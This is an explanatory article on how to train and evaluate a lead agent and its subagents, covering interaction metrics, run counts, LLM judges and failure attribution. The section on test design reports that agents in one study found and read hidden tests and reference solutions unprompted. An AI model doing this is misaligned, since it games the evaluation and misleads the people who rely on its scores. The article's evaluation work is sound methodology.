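Developers can also change the lead by training it while they leave the subagents as they are. Earlier, P(b | lead) stood for the probability that a lead writes a set of briefs b. Let θ be the numbers inside the lead's model that training adjusts, and let R be a reward for the team's final result. A common method of reinforcement learning changes θ in the direction of

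E[R × ∇ log P(b | lead)]

where E is the average over many runs and ∇ shows how to change θ to make those briefs more likely. Briefs that lead to good results become more probable, and in practice developers usually subtract an average reward so that poor briefs become less probable. The subagents' response rule doesn't appear in ∇ log P(b | lead) because it doesn't depend on θ. The lead can learn from what its subagents return without anyone looking inside them, just as it would learn from a search engine.

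In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained a single lead for a team of ordinary models that received no extra training. The other agents propose answers to a question, and the lead learns to judge and combine them. Training also improved the lead's performance when it worked alone, so part of the improvement came from the lead getting better at solving problems, not only from better coordination.

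Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the "agent swarm" in its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, in a similar way. It trained the lead to divide up tasks and start subagents in parallel while keeping the subagents frozen. If both roles learn at once, developers can't tell from a failed run whether the plan or its execution was at fault. Moonshot also rewarded the lead for starting parallel subagents, because a lead in training can fall back on doing everything itself, one step at a time.

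A lead trained this way learns which briefs work for the subagents it had during training. If those subagents often missed details, it may have learned to spell out every step. More capable subagents might not need such detailed instructions, and if they behave like the larger specialists in Jiang and colleagues' study, they would also be somewhat less likely to follow them. A developer who upgrades the subagents should therefore test the whole team again, even if the lead hasn't changed.

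## How to measure interaction between agents

A team of agents can break a shared rule even when each agent stays within its own limits. Ma and colleagues built a simulated customer service department in which agents for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation deal with the same customer in turn. Each agent may pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company also caps the total that one customer can receive. If each agent may pay up to $100 and the cap is $250, three agents that each pay $90 stay within their own limits but together exceed the cap by $20. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, nor would scoring the team only on whether it resolved the customer's complaint.

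Ma and colleagues record six facts about each run: whether a given failure could have arisen, whether a step such as a check went wrong, whether the failure occurred, whether it reached the final decision or the outside world, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the team completed its task. An edit to a lead agent could double the number of skipped checks without changing the final score if a later step caught the mistakes.

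In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. They recommend testing all the agents together, in the configuration they will work in and over several rounds, because interaction failures often take time to develop. They suggest starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding faults such as a missing subagent or contradictory tool results. Such tests are expensive, and the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents. Most existing tests are therefore simplified simulations, which can differ a lot from real use.

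Two teams can also reach the same score in different ways. In Fukui's code reviews, groups found the planted errors whatever kind of lead they had, so the results could not have revealed a change in how the agents communicated. *Coordination Matters* (2026), which studies agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than LLMs, calls two teams outcome-similar if their scores differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and separately compares how they coordinate.

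### Recording a run as a network

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) represented 1,902 runs of small programming tasks as networks. The teams had between one and 16 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nodes are agents and files. A message is a link from one agent to another, writing a file is a link from the agent to the file, and reading a file is a link from the file to the agent. Each link records the time, the size and the number of tokens used. Including files matters because many agents can read a file that another agent wrote earlier, without any message passing between them.

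Runs that passed the same tests could differ severalfold in messages, file activity and tokens. Which agents messaged each other depended strongly on the task. Nearly all pairs exchanged messages when each agent held part of a specification, but few pairs did when each agent owned a step in a chain of calculations. Comparisons between two versions of a lead agent should therefore use the same tasks, or a difference between the tasks could look like an effect of the lead.

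One of the comparisons is similar to editing a lead agent's prompt. In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, and the other prompts did not change. The named agent did not become a hub for communication, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. Destefanis and Aste found the same in a separate set of 244 runs. This is evidence that a small edit can have little effect, but the coordinator lacked the main powers of a lead agent because the software had already divided up the work. Each configuration also had only ten runs, too few to detect a modest effect on its success rate.

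The records can also show where a failure arose. Teams of eight agents failed all ten attempts at an eight-step calculation because they never agreed on whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed rounding in every run, but the decision concerned the boundary between two agents' steps, and neither agent was responsible for it.

Message counts alone don't show whether agents are cooperating usefully. In teams of eight that shared a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. The interaction network also omits files that agents open through the command line and the content of messages. For a lead and its subagents, an experimenter should keep the text of every brief and report along with the network's links.

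### Overhead, overlap and error amplification

The most widely used set of coordination measures comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared 260 configurations. They tested nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two more, each in five arrangements. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line jobs. All the models in the main study date from 2025 or earlier.

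Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with three independent agents whose outputs the system simply joined, three peers that debated, a lead with three subagents, and a hybrid in which the subagents could also message one another. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout, and matched the total number of steps that single agents and teams could take so that a team would not do better merely by working longer.

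If T is the number of reasoning turns a system takes and S is its success rate, two of the measures are

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

efficiency = S_team / (T_team / T_single)

Message density is the number of messages between agents per reasoning turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a team with a lead took 27.7. The team's overhead was therefore (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%, and its efficiency was 0.463 / 3.85, or 0.12.

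| Measure | Single agent | Independent agents | Debating peers | Lead and subagents | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Error amplification in traces | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

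Overhead here is measured in turns, not tokens. A team can take four times as many turns without using four times as many tokens if its turns are shorter, so both are worth recording. Efficiency adds no information once success and overhead are known, because it is success divided by a function of overhead.

The paper defines redundancy in two ways, as the average similarity of the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. These measures can differ a great deal, because two subagents may research the same question and reach opposite conclusions, or write similar-looking reports on different companies. In experiments on a lead agent, a direct count of overlapping work is easier to interpret. If one subagent opens ten web pages and another opens eight, with three in common, they opened 15 different pages and the overlap is 3/15, or 20%. The experimenter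 should also record the number of subagents, which Kim and colleagues fixed at three but many lead agents choose themselves.

Error amplification needs the most care. The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a lead have become the study's best-known result, and Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the lead checking its subagents' work. But these figures are estimates, from the tokens in the traces, of how errors spread and create extra work. They do not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many answers wrong. For wrong answers the measure is

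amplification of failures = (1 − S_team) / (1 − S_single)

With the average success rates in the table, this ratio is 1.18 (0.630 / 0.534) for independent agents and 1.01 for teams with a lead. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio.

A regression also tested whether the measures predict success. With the other measures included, error amplification had no significant effect (p = 0.66), and its effect was not significantly larger for tasks with many tools (p = 0.33). It seemed to do more harm on tasks where single agents already succeeded often (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients at once.

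However, the regression can't show whether spreading errors matter. Kim and colleagues gave each of the five arrangements a single value of each measure and used it for every benchmark, and five values are too few to separate the effects of five measures. The measures also improved prediction only slightly. A model using only the LLM's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success in held-out data, and the full model explained 37.3%. A developer testing a lead should calculate the measures for every run instead of reusing these values.

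The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Teams with a lead scored higher than single agents on financial analysis (0.631 to 0.349) but lower on Minecraft planning (0.282 to 0.568), where each step depends on the last. In a small check on web research with three newer models, teams with a lead beat single agents by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2, 8 with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 14 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models, so the poor result for independent agents may not hold for all newer models.

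### Separating cooperation from extra computing

When a team does better than a single agent, van Duijn and colleagues point out, the cause could be the collaboration, the rules for coordinating, the wording of the role prompts or simply the extra computation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called collaboration gain to separate out the computation:

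Γ = (team's performance) / (best performance of a single agent with the same budget)

A Γ above 1 means the team did better than a single agent could with the same budget. From Kim and colleagues' scores, Γ for a lead and subagents would be about 1.8 on financial analysis and 0.5 on Minecraft planning. These values are rough because Fan and colleagues require a comparison with the best single-agent method the budget allows, which might mean producing several answers and choosing between them. A ratio can also exaggerate small gains, since a rise from 2% to 3% gives a Γ of 1.5.

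The same problem arises when comparing two versions of a lead agent. If an edit makes the lead start more subagents and the score rises, the extra tokens they use may be the reason. Raising the old version's token budget to match would show how much of the improvement remains.

Few benchmarks collect the data for such comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that most of the benchmarks it reviewed report only task success, not the time saved by parallel work, the quality of collaboration or the coordination overhead. *Silo-Bench* (2026), by contrast, compares full success with partial correctness. A large gap between the two suggests that the agents obtained much of the information they needed but failed to combine it.

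### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Riedl tests for information that only the combination of agents contains. In the guessing game, ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum rises by 50 and is probably too high next time. The agents have to respond differently from one another to succeed.

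Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, job, personality and values. The third prompt was the persona prompt plus an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

The test uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Either switch alone gives no information about the lamp, but the two together give one bit, which settles the matter. Information that exists only in the combination is called synergy. One of Riedl's measures of it is

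synergy score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t, the difference between the sum of the agents' guesses and the target. Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. The score can miss synergy because information that all ten agents share is subtracted ten times.

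Riedl recalculated the score on scrambled data to check that a positive result wasn't noise. Mixing up which agent made which guess destroys any stable roles. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves that agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others.

Pooled over hundreds of groups, the scores were above chance with all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% significance level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence therefore comes from combining groups, and a developer could not use the test to certify a single run.

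Other measures distinguished the prompts more clearly. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of sets of three agents predicted the group's next error. The result was about zero with the plain and persona prompts but clearly positive with the instruction to think about others. Pairs of agents already provided most of this predictive information, so the result doesn't show that three-way coordination had developed. The added instruction also strengthened the stable differences between agents that personas had produced.

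The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. The wording changed how the agents coordinated but had no clear effect on the result, so a final score would miss the change. Synergy alone did not predict success. Groups did better when they had both synergy and shared information, though Riedl cautions that the link to performance is hard to establish. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

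If the test were applied to a lead and its subagents, subagents following the same plan would behave in related ways even if they never communicated, and the measures would count this as coordination. An experimenter could compare runs in which the lead sends new instructions each round with runs in which it sends only the first brief. The test also needs a number for each agent in each of many rounds, which a research task, unlike a guessing game, does not naturally produce.

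### Checking that the prompts didn't dictate the result

A pattern in the traces is not emergent if the experimenter wrote it into the prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six criteria for studies that use groups of LLMs to simulate human society:

- **Profile:** the agents have different backgrounds.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another's actual behaviour, not to statistics that the researcher has written.
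- **Memory:** they retain and update what they learn over time.
- **Minimal control:** the prompts don't push them towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** the researcher compares the results with data about people, not only with a theory.

Of 576 studies from 350 papers, 91.1% broke at least one criterion and 2.4% demonstrably met all six. Most met the criteria for interaction (92.6%) and memory (83.5%), but fewer than half met those for minimal control, unawareness and realism.

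Repeating five of the experiments showed how much this can matter. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. In an experiment on friendship and enmity, agents originally received a complete list of who liked whom. When they had to work this out from conversation, and other changes were made to meet the criteria, the share of relationships that fitted a well-known theory fell from 61% to 34%. Of the changes tested separately, hiding the purpose of the experiment had the largest effect, while making the agents interact had little effect.

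Only some of the six criteria apply to a lead and its subagents. A research system doesn't need agents with different backgrounds or behaviour that resembles people's. Interaction does matter, because an experimenter who writes the briefs by hand is testing how subagents respond to text, not how they work with a lead. Minimal control matters too. If an edit asks the lead to reduce duplicated work and the overlap falls, the lead has followed an instruction. A fall in overlap would be more surprising after an unrelated edit, such as a change to the format of the final report.

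It may become harder to keep models unaware of a simulation's purpose. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, worked out the purpose in 65% of cases. Models from about a year earlier did so in 51% of cases, but the two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one comes from a different, smaller sample of papers.

### Designing a test of a lead change

To measure how adding a sentence to a lead's prompt affects the subagents, a developer has to keep everything in the subagents' setup the same, including the exact version of each model. For web research, saved copies of pages prevent changes to the web from affecting the comparison. The developer then runs both versions of the lead on the same tasks, alternating between versions so that a change in the model provider's service isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit.

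The developer also needs to compare separate sets of runs of the old version. Destefanis and Aste ran their teams of equals twice with identical prompts. On the chained task, the two sets of runs gave almost the same results. On the task with a divided specification, they gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size, even though the two sets overlapped in time. If the second set had used a slightly different prompt, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the prompt.

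Repeating each version on each task gives an estimate of this run-to-run variation. For a measure such as the number of searches, the standard error of the average difference between the versions is

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/R) / n]

Here n is the number of tasks, R is the number of runs of each version on each task, σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, and τ is how much the true effect of the edit varies from task to task. Suppose σ is 4 searches and τ is 2. With 200 runs in total, the developer could run 20 tasks five times with each version, 50 tasks twice or 100 tasks once. The standard errors of the average effect would be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.60 searches. Spreading the runs over more tasks makes the average more precise, but the developer can't estimate σ from a single run of each version per task. Running 50 tasks twice would be a good compromise. Only more runs of a particular task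 will help show whether the edit changed behaviour on that task.

The developer should compare outcomes and interaction measures in the same runs. Useful measures for a lead include the number of subagents, the overlap between their searches, the tokens and tool calls each one uses, and plan adherence. The developer should look at the full distribution of each measure as well as the average, because an average can hide the fact that a lead switches between using one agent and ten.

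Using more measures increases the risk of a false alarm. With six independent measures, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to change when nothing has is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Researchers can keep the risk at 5% by choosing one main measure before the runs and using the others only to suggest later tests. They can also compare the edit to the lead agent with an equally small edit to a subagent.

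The answers must also be out of the agents' reach, because otherwise an edit that made agents better at finding them would raise their score without improving their work. In Destefanis and Aste's main runs, agents found and read the hidden tests and the reference solution, though no prompt had told them to look. When the researchers repeated key conditions with dummy files in place of the real ones, agents still tried to open the files in about four-fifths of runs.

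### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends mostly on how large an effect the developer wants to detect. For success rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the standard formula for the number of independent runs per version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For a rise from 30% to 80%, p̄ is 0.55 and this gives 1.89² / 0.5² ≈ 14.3, so 15 runs per version are enough.

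| Change in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 30% to 80% | 15 |
| 30% to 50% | 93 |
| 60% to 80% | 82 |
| 60% to 70% | 356 |

Anthropic advises developers to start with about 20 test queries rather than put off testing until they have hundreds. Twenty are enough to detect the improvement in its early-development example, where the success rate rises from 30% to 80%. But if a system already succeeds 60% of the time, the rate must rise to about 96% for 20 runs per version to detect the change reliably. They would detect a rise to 70% about one time in ten.

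Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the success rate rises from 60% to 70% because 15% of all tasks are solved only by the new version and 5% only by the old one. About 155 tasks, each run once with each version, would then be enough to detect the gain. But using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed if results vary so much between runs that success with one version doesn't predict success with the other.

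Repeating 20 queries many times can give a precise estimate of the effect on those queries, but the effect on other tasks may differ, so repetition doesn't replace testing hundreds of different queries.

Detecting a change in an interaction measure may take far fewer runs than detecting a change in the success rate. If the number of searches per run has a standard deviation of 10, about 63 runs per version are enough to detect a change of 5 in the average, and 16 are enough to detect a change of 10. A developer may therefore learn that an edit has changed how the subagents work long before learning whether it has improved the answers.

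### LLM judges and human reviewers

A program can easily count subagents or compare payments with a cap, but it is hard to check automatically whether a brief is clear or a report is complete. Anthropic scored reports from its Research system with an LLM judge, using a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use. It tried separate judges for each aspect, but a single call to one model gave the most consistent results and the closest match to human judgements. That call produced scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail grade. The judge worked especially well when a question had a clear answer.

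Anthropic also advises judging whether agents reach the right final state instead of checking every step, because different runs can take different valid routes. For long tasks, it suggests checking the state at several points. This is sensible for deciding whether a system works. To find out how an edit to the lead changed the subagents, the developer also has to examine the steps, without treating every new route as a mistake.

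Judges can disagree widely about the same text. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, six LLMs read the prompts of published simulations and decided whether each met the criterion of minimal control. GPT-5.6 Terra said that 28% did, and Gemini 3.7 Flash said 73%. The researchers compared the judges with people on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

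A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 75% of items and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.5. The six judges' kappas ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, with an average of 0.49. The models often flagged prompts that gave agents personality traits, but the human experts considered those prompts legitimate.

Even unbiased mistakes by a judge make an effect harder to detect. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good reports and also 20% of bad ones. A true rise in the share of good reports from 60% to 70% then looks like a rise from 62% to 69%, and detecting it takes about 720 runs per version instead of 356. It is worse if the edit changes the reports' style and the judge prefers the new style, because the scores would then show an improvement that isn't there. Reid and colleagues warn that a judge may also make the same mistakes as the system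 it evaluates or be too ready to agree with it. It would help to use a judge from another model family, hide which version produced each report and have people score a sample from both versions.

Ma and colleagues use a judge only when they can't determine an outcome directly from records, such as the list of payments. They then check the judge's evidence against the recorded steps. This approach would also suit a comparison of briefs, where researchers could require the judge to quote the sentence that tells a subagent what to leave out.

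People can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a rubric. Human testers noticed the early Research agents' preference for search-optimised pages, and new guidance on sources in the prompts helped correct it. But people reading long traces get tired and start to trust the system's output. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the material to measure how many reviewers catch, and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in completed runs. Before testing a lead agent, a developer could similarly remove a necessary fact from some briefs and check whether reviewers notice.

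## How to find which agent caused a change in behaviour

Suppose a developer edits a lead agent's prompt, and the system starts getting questions wrong that it used to get right. The trace of a failed run will often contain an obvious mistake by a subagent, such as a program that crashes. But that mistake may have resulted from an earlier one, or it may be unrelated to the wrong answer.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a system had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and wrongly answered "North". Given the trace, Qwen3-8B attributed the error to the coding agent, whose program had failed at step 6. The actual cause was at step 2, where the web-browsing agent had fetched a sales file with the wrong date, but this mistake became apparent only at step 11. The browsing agent may not have been at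 fault either, since a lead agent can cause the same failure by leaving the date out of its brief.

Explaining a change in behaviour requires comparing versions, because a mistake found in a failed run may have been just as common before the change. Suppose a subagent misreads a date in 10% of runs under both versions of a lead agent. The old lead checked dates and caught most of these errors, but the new one doesn't check them. The failed traces will all show the subagent's mistake, but the edit to the lead caused the rise in failures.

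### MAST, a list of failure types

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used way to describe failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They worked with six expert annotators and derived 14 failure modes, in three groups, from 150 traces. They used grounded theory, in which researchers read the data first and build categories from what they find.

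| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
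| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. An LLM annotator's agreement with the experts was 0.77. The public data set now has 1,642 labelled traces, from models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama that are much older than those of late 2026.

Whether 150 traces are enough depends on how rare the failures are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 analysis of 3,211 failed runs, used its own set of categories. Samples of 50 runs contained every broad category, and samples of 200 contained 92% of the 26 detailed categories. MAST's three groups are therefore probably sound, but its list of failure modes may lack some rare ones.

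A MAST label identifies a behaviour but not its cause. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours that look similar can have different root causes. For example, a subagent that doesn't report a blocked website has withheld information, but it may have done so because the lead asked for only a single number. The labelled behaviour also may not have caused the failure, since Cemri and colleagues found verification failures in many successful runs too.

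Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, examined what the label "inter-agent misalignment" covers by looking for cases in which one agent failed to take account of what another knew or intended. They excluded 258 of 423 traces with this label because the "partner" was only a program that ran code for an agent solving maths problems, although they had checked only eight of these individually. In a partly different set of 242 traces, they found a clear case in 39, and there may have been more because their criteria were strict. In one of the 39, a coding agent put a clock time in a field that accepts only a whole hour, and the testing agent needed to check the format before testing the schedule. A developer can't tell from the label which of the two agents to fix.

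Counting labels before and after an edit can suggest where to look, but the counts also depend on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, notes that several misalignment modes can't occur without communication. If an edit causes a lead agent to start delegating, cases of ignored input may appear because there is now input to ignore.

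Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object that nobody can tell from a system's design which of the 14 modes to expect. To try to link design to errors, they organised copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and had them forecast 100 events. Three of their five advance predictions about the type of forecasting error were right, but no difference between any two designs was significant after correction for multiple tests.

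### Naming the agent and the step automatically

Automatic failure attribution goes further than a category and names the agent and the step responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step as

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Here τ is the original run, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that results from correcting the action at step t and letting everything after it adjust. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Step t* is the decisive error, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

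Attributing a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have prevented it tends to put the blame on lead agents, because they act first. If either a clearer brief or a more careful subagent would have prevented the failure, the lead counts as the cause under this definition, even though a developer might find it easier to fix the subagent.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, all on questions from GAIA and a similar test, AssistantBench. Most of the runs have at most ten steps and come from teams assembled by an algorithm. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

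GPT-4o was best at finding the right agent when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of cases). It was best at finding the right step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake (14.2%). On the longest logs, its step accuracy was close to zero.

*AgenTracer* is a method for producing training data by rerunning failed runs. A model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns everything after it. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. The method also damages single steps in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on more than 2,000 examples, with the reward

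R = ½ exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2) + ½ [1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0]

where t̂ is the step the model names. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. Naming the right agent but missing the step by one earns 0.80, and missing it by two earns 0.57.

The labels can be wrong when a rerun succeeds by luck. Suppose a failed run would succeed 20% of the time if rerun from any step without a correction, and the real error is at the fifth step. The method tests the four earlier steps first, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly appears decisive is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Repeating each rerun several times, with and without the correction, would reduce this problem.

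*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs neither training nor reruns. An LLM lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of which steps depend on which. It then predicts how the result would change if the steps were correct up to a given point, and looks for the step that makes the most difference. In one Magentic-One run, the system had to find a missing character in a program. The web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the lead passed them on unchecked at step 9. At step 12, another agent made up a solution. *DCFA* identifies step 12 as decisive and the lead's mistake as contributing. A developer who had just edited the lead's prompt to remove an instruction to check sources would be more interested in step 9.

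When given the correct answer to each question, *DCFA* found the right step in up to 53.2% of the short runs (with DeepSeek-R1) and 24.1% of the Magentic-One runs (with GPT-5). It took about five minutes per run, compared with 15 seconds for reading the whole log at once.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the best step accuracies reported on Who&When as of August 2026, obtained by running its method on Claude Opus 5. The table shows the percentage of cases each method got right without seeing the correct answer.

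| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| AgenTracer's trained model | 63.7 | 37.3 | 63.8 | 20.7 |
| Opus 5, step by step | 54.4 | 42.4 | 58.6 | 25.9 |
| Influence graphs, Opus 5 | 71.2 | 55.2 | 63.8 | 29.3 |

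Even the best method missed the exact step in about 70% of the Magentic-One runs. Influence graphs beat plain prompting of the same model there by only two runs out of 58. They clearly helped on the short runs, and worked almost as well with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, at 54.0%. Another method, CHIEF, named the right agent in 72.4% of the Magentic-One runs. Some results on other tests are higher, such as those of *ASCon* (2026), a small trained model that scored 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps on its own main test set. AgentSoV's higher step accuracy on Magentic-One, mentioned earlier, came from a set of runs on which guessing also did better.

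A method can also score highly by relying on where errors usually occur instead of on what happened in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based only on position. Some failures have no single decisive step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that they often result from several compounding errors.

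A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. According to *ReCast* (2026), it has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly perfect, so multi-agent runs are now the harder test. A run with one planted error is simpler than a natural failure with several causes.

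Attribution may be more useful for comparing many runs than for explaining one. On the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent under all three prompting methods, as did the experts. A developer could compare the share of failures attributed to each agent before and after an edit. But a judge that tends to attribute failures to the browsing agent regardless of the cause would also have matched the experts' result. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that LLM judges can attribute the same failure to different causes.

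### Replaying stored briefs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript doesn't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They recommend restoring an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and running the agent again. For a lead and its subagents, the natural thing to change is the brief.

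1. Run the old and new leads on the same tasks, and store everything each subagent receives, including its brief, tools, permissions, step limit and starting files.
2. Give the old lead's briefs to the unchanged subagents, several times each. The subagents should behave much as they did in the original runs. If they don't, the stored material is incomplete.
3. Give the new lead's briefs to the same subagents, just as many times, alternating between old and new.
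4. Compare the two sets of replays on a measure chosen in advance.

If the subagents' behaviour changes only when they receive the new briefs, the lead agent affects them through the briefs. If both sets of briefs produce the same behaviour but the original runs differed, the lead must affect the subagents in another way, such as through messages it sends during a run.

Suppose a developer tells the lead to keep its final report short. On 20 questions, with one subagent each, the average number of searches falls by a third. The developer replays each brief five times.

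| Runs | Searches per subagent |
|---|---|
| Old lead, original runs | 12.0 |
| New lead, original runs | 8.0 |
| Old briefs, replayed | 11.8 |
| New briefs, replayed | 8.2 |
| New briefs without the request for a short answer, replayed | 11.4 |

The replays with old and new briefs differ by 3.6 searches, or 90% of the original drop of 4. With the run-to-run variation assumed in the previous section, the standard error is about 0.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer reads the new briefs and sees that the lead now asks subagents for short answers too. Deleting that request restores 3.2 of the 3.6 searches. The developer can then tell the lead that the limit applies only to the final report.

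Deleting or adding one piece of a brief at a time also helps to separate the effect of better instructions from the effect of extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that many comparisons of multi-agent designs confuse the two. If the new briefs work better and also contain a useful date, the developer can add the date to the old briefs and replay them to see whether the date explains the improvement.

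The same approach works for the reports that subagents send back. Suppose the edit lowers the share of correct final answers from 70% to 60%. If the new lead still gets 69% right when it reads subagent reports stored from before the edit, it is combining reports about as well as the old lead did, and the problem is in the reports it now receives.

### Where replay fails

Live websites can change between the original run and the replay. Replaying with saved pages partly avoids this, but a new brief may lead a subagent to search for pages that nobody saved. On the live web, alternating between runs with the old and new briefs at least exposes both sets of runs to the same changes.

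When the lead works in several rounds, its second set of briefs depends on the first set of reports. A stored second brief might say "check the three companies you found" when the replayed subagent found only two. The developer can replay the first round, then let each lead continue from its own results. To test a later round, the developer has to restore the whole system to its state just before that round.

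Shared files create a similar difficulty, because what a subagent does depends on what others have already written. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each fix began with a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when it began with the code left by earlier fixes. A replay that starts from the wrong files could easily change the results more than the edit being tested.

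A run restored from a saved state can behave differently from the original even when the copy appears perfect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each one. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Saving that position too removed every difference. Comparing copies or final scores would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of the same state always agreed with one another and the scores never changed.

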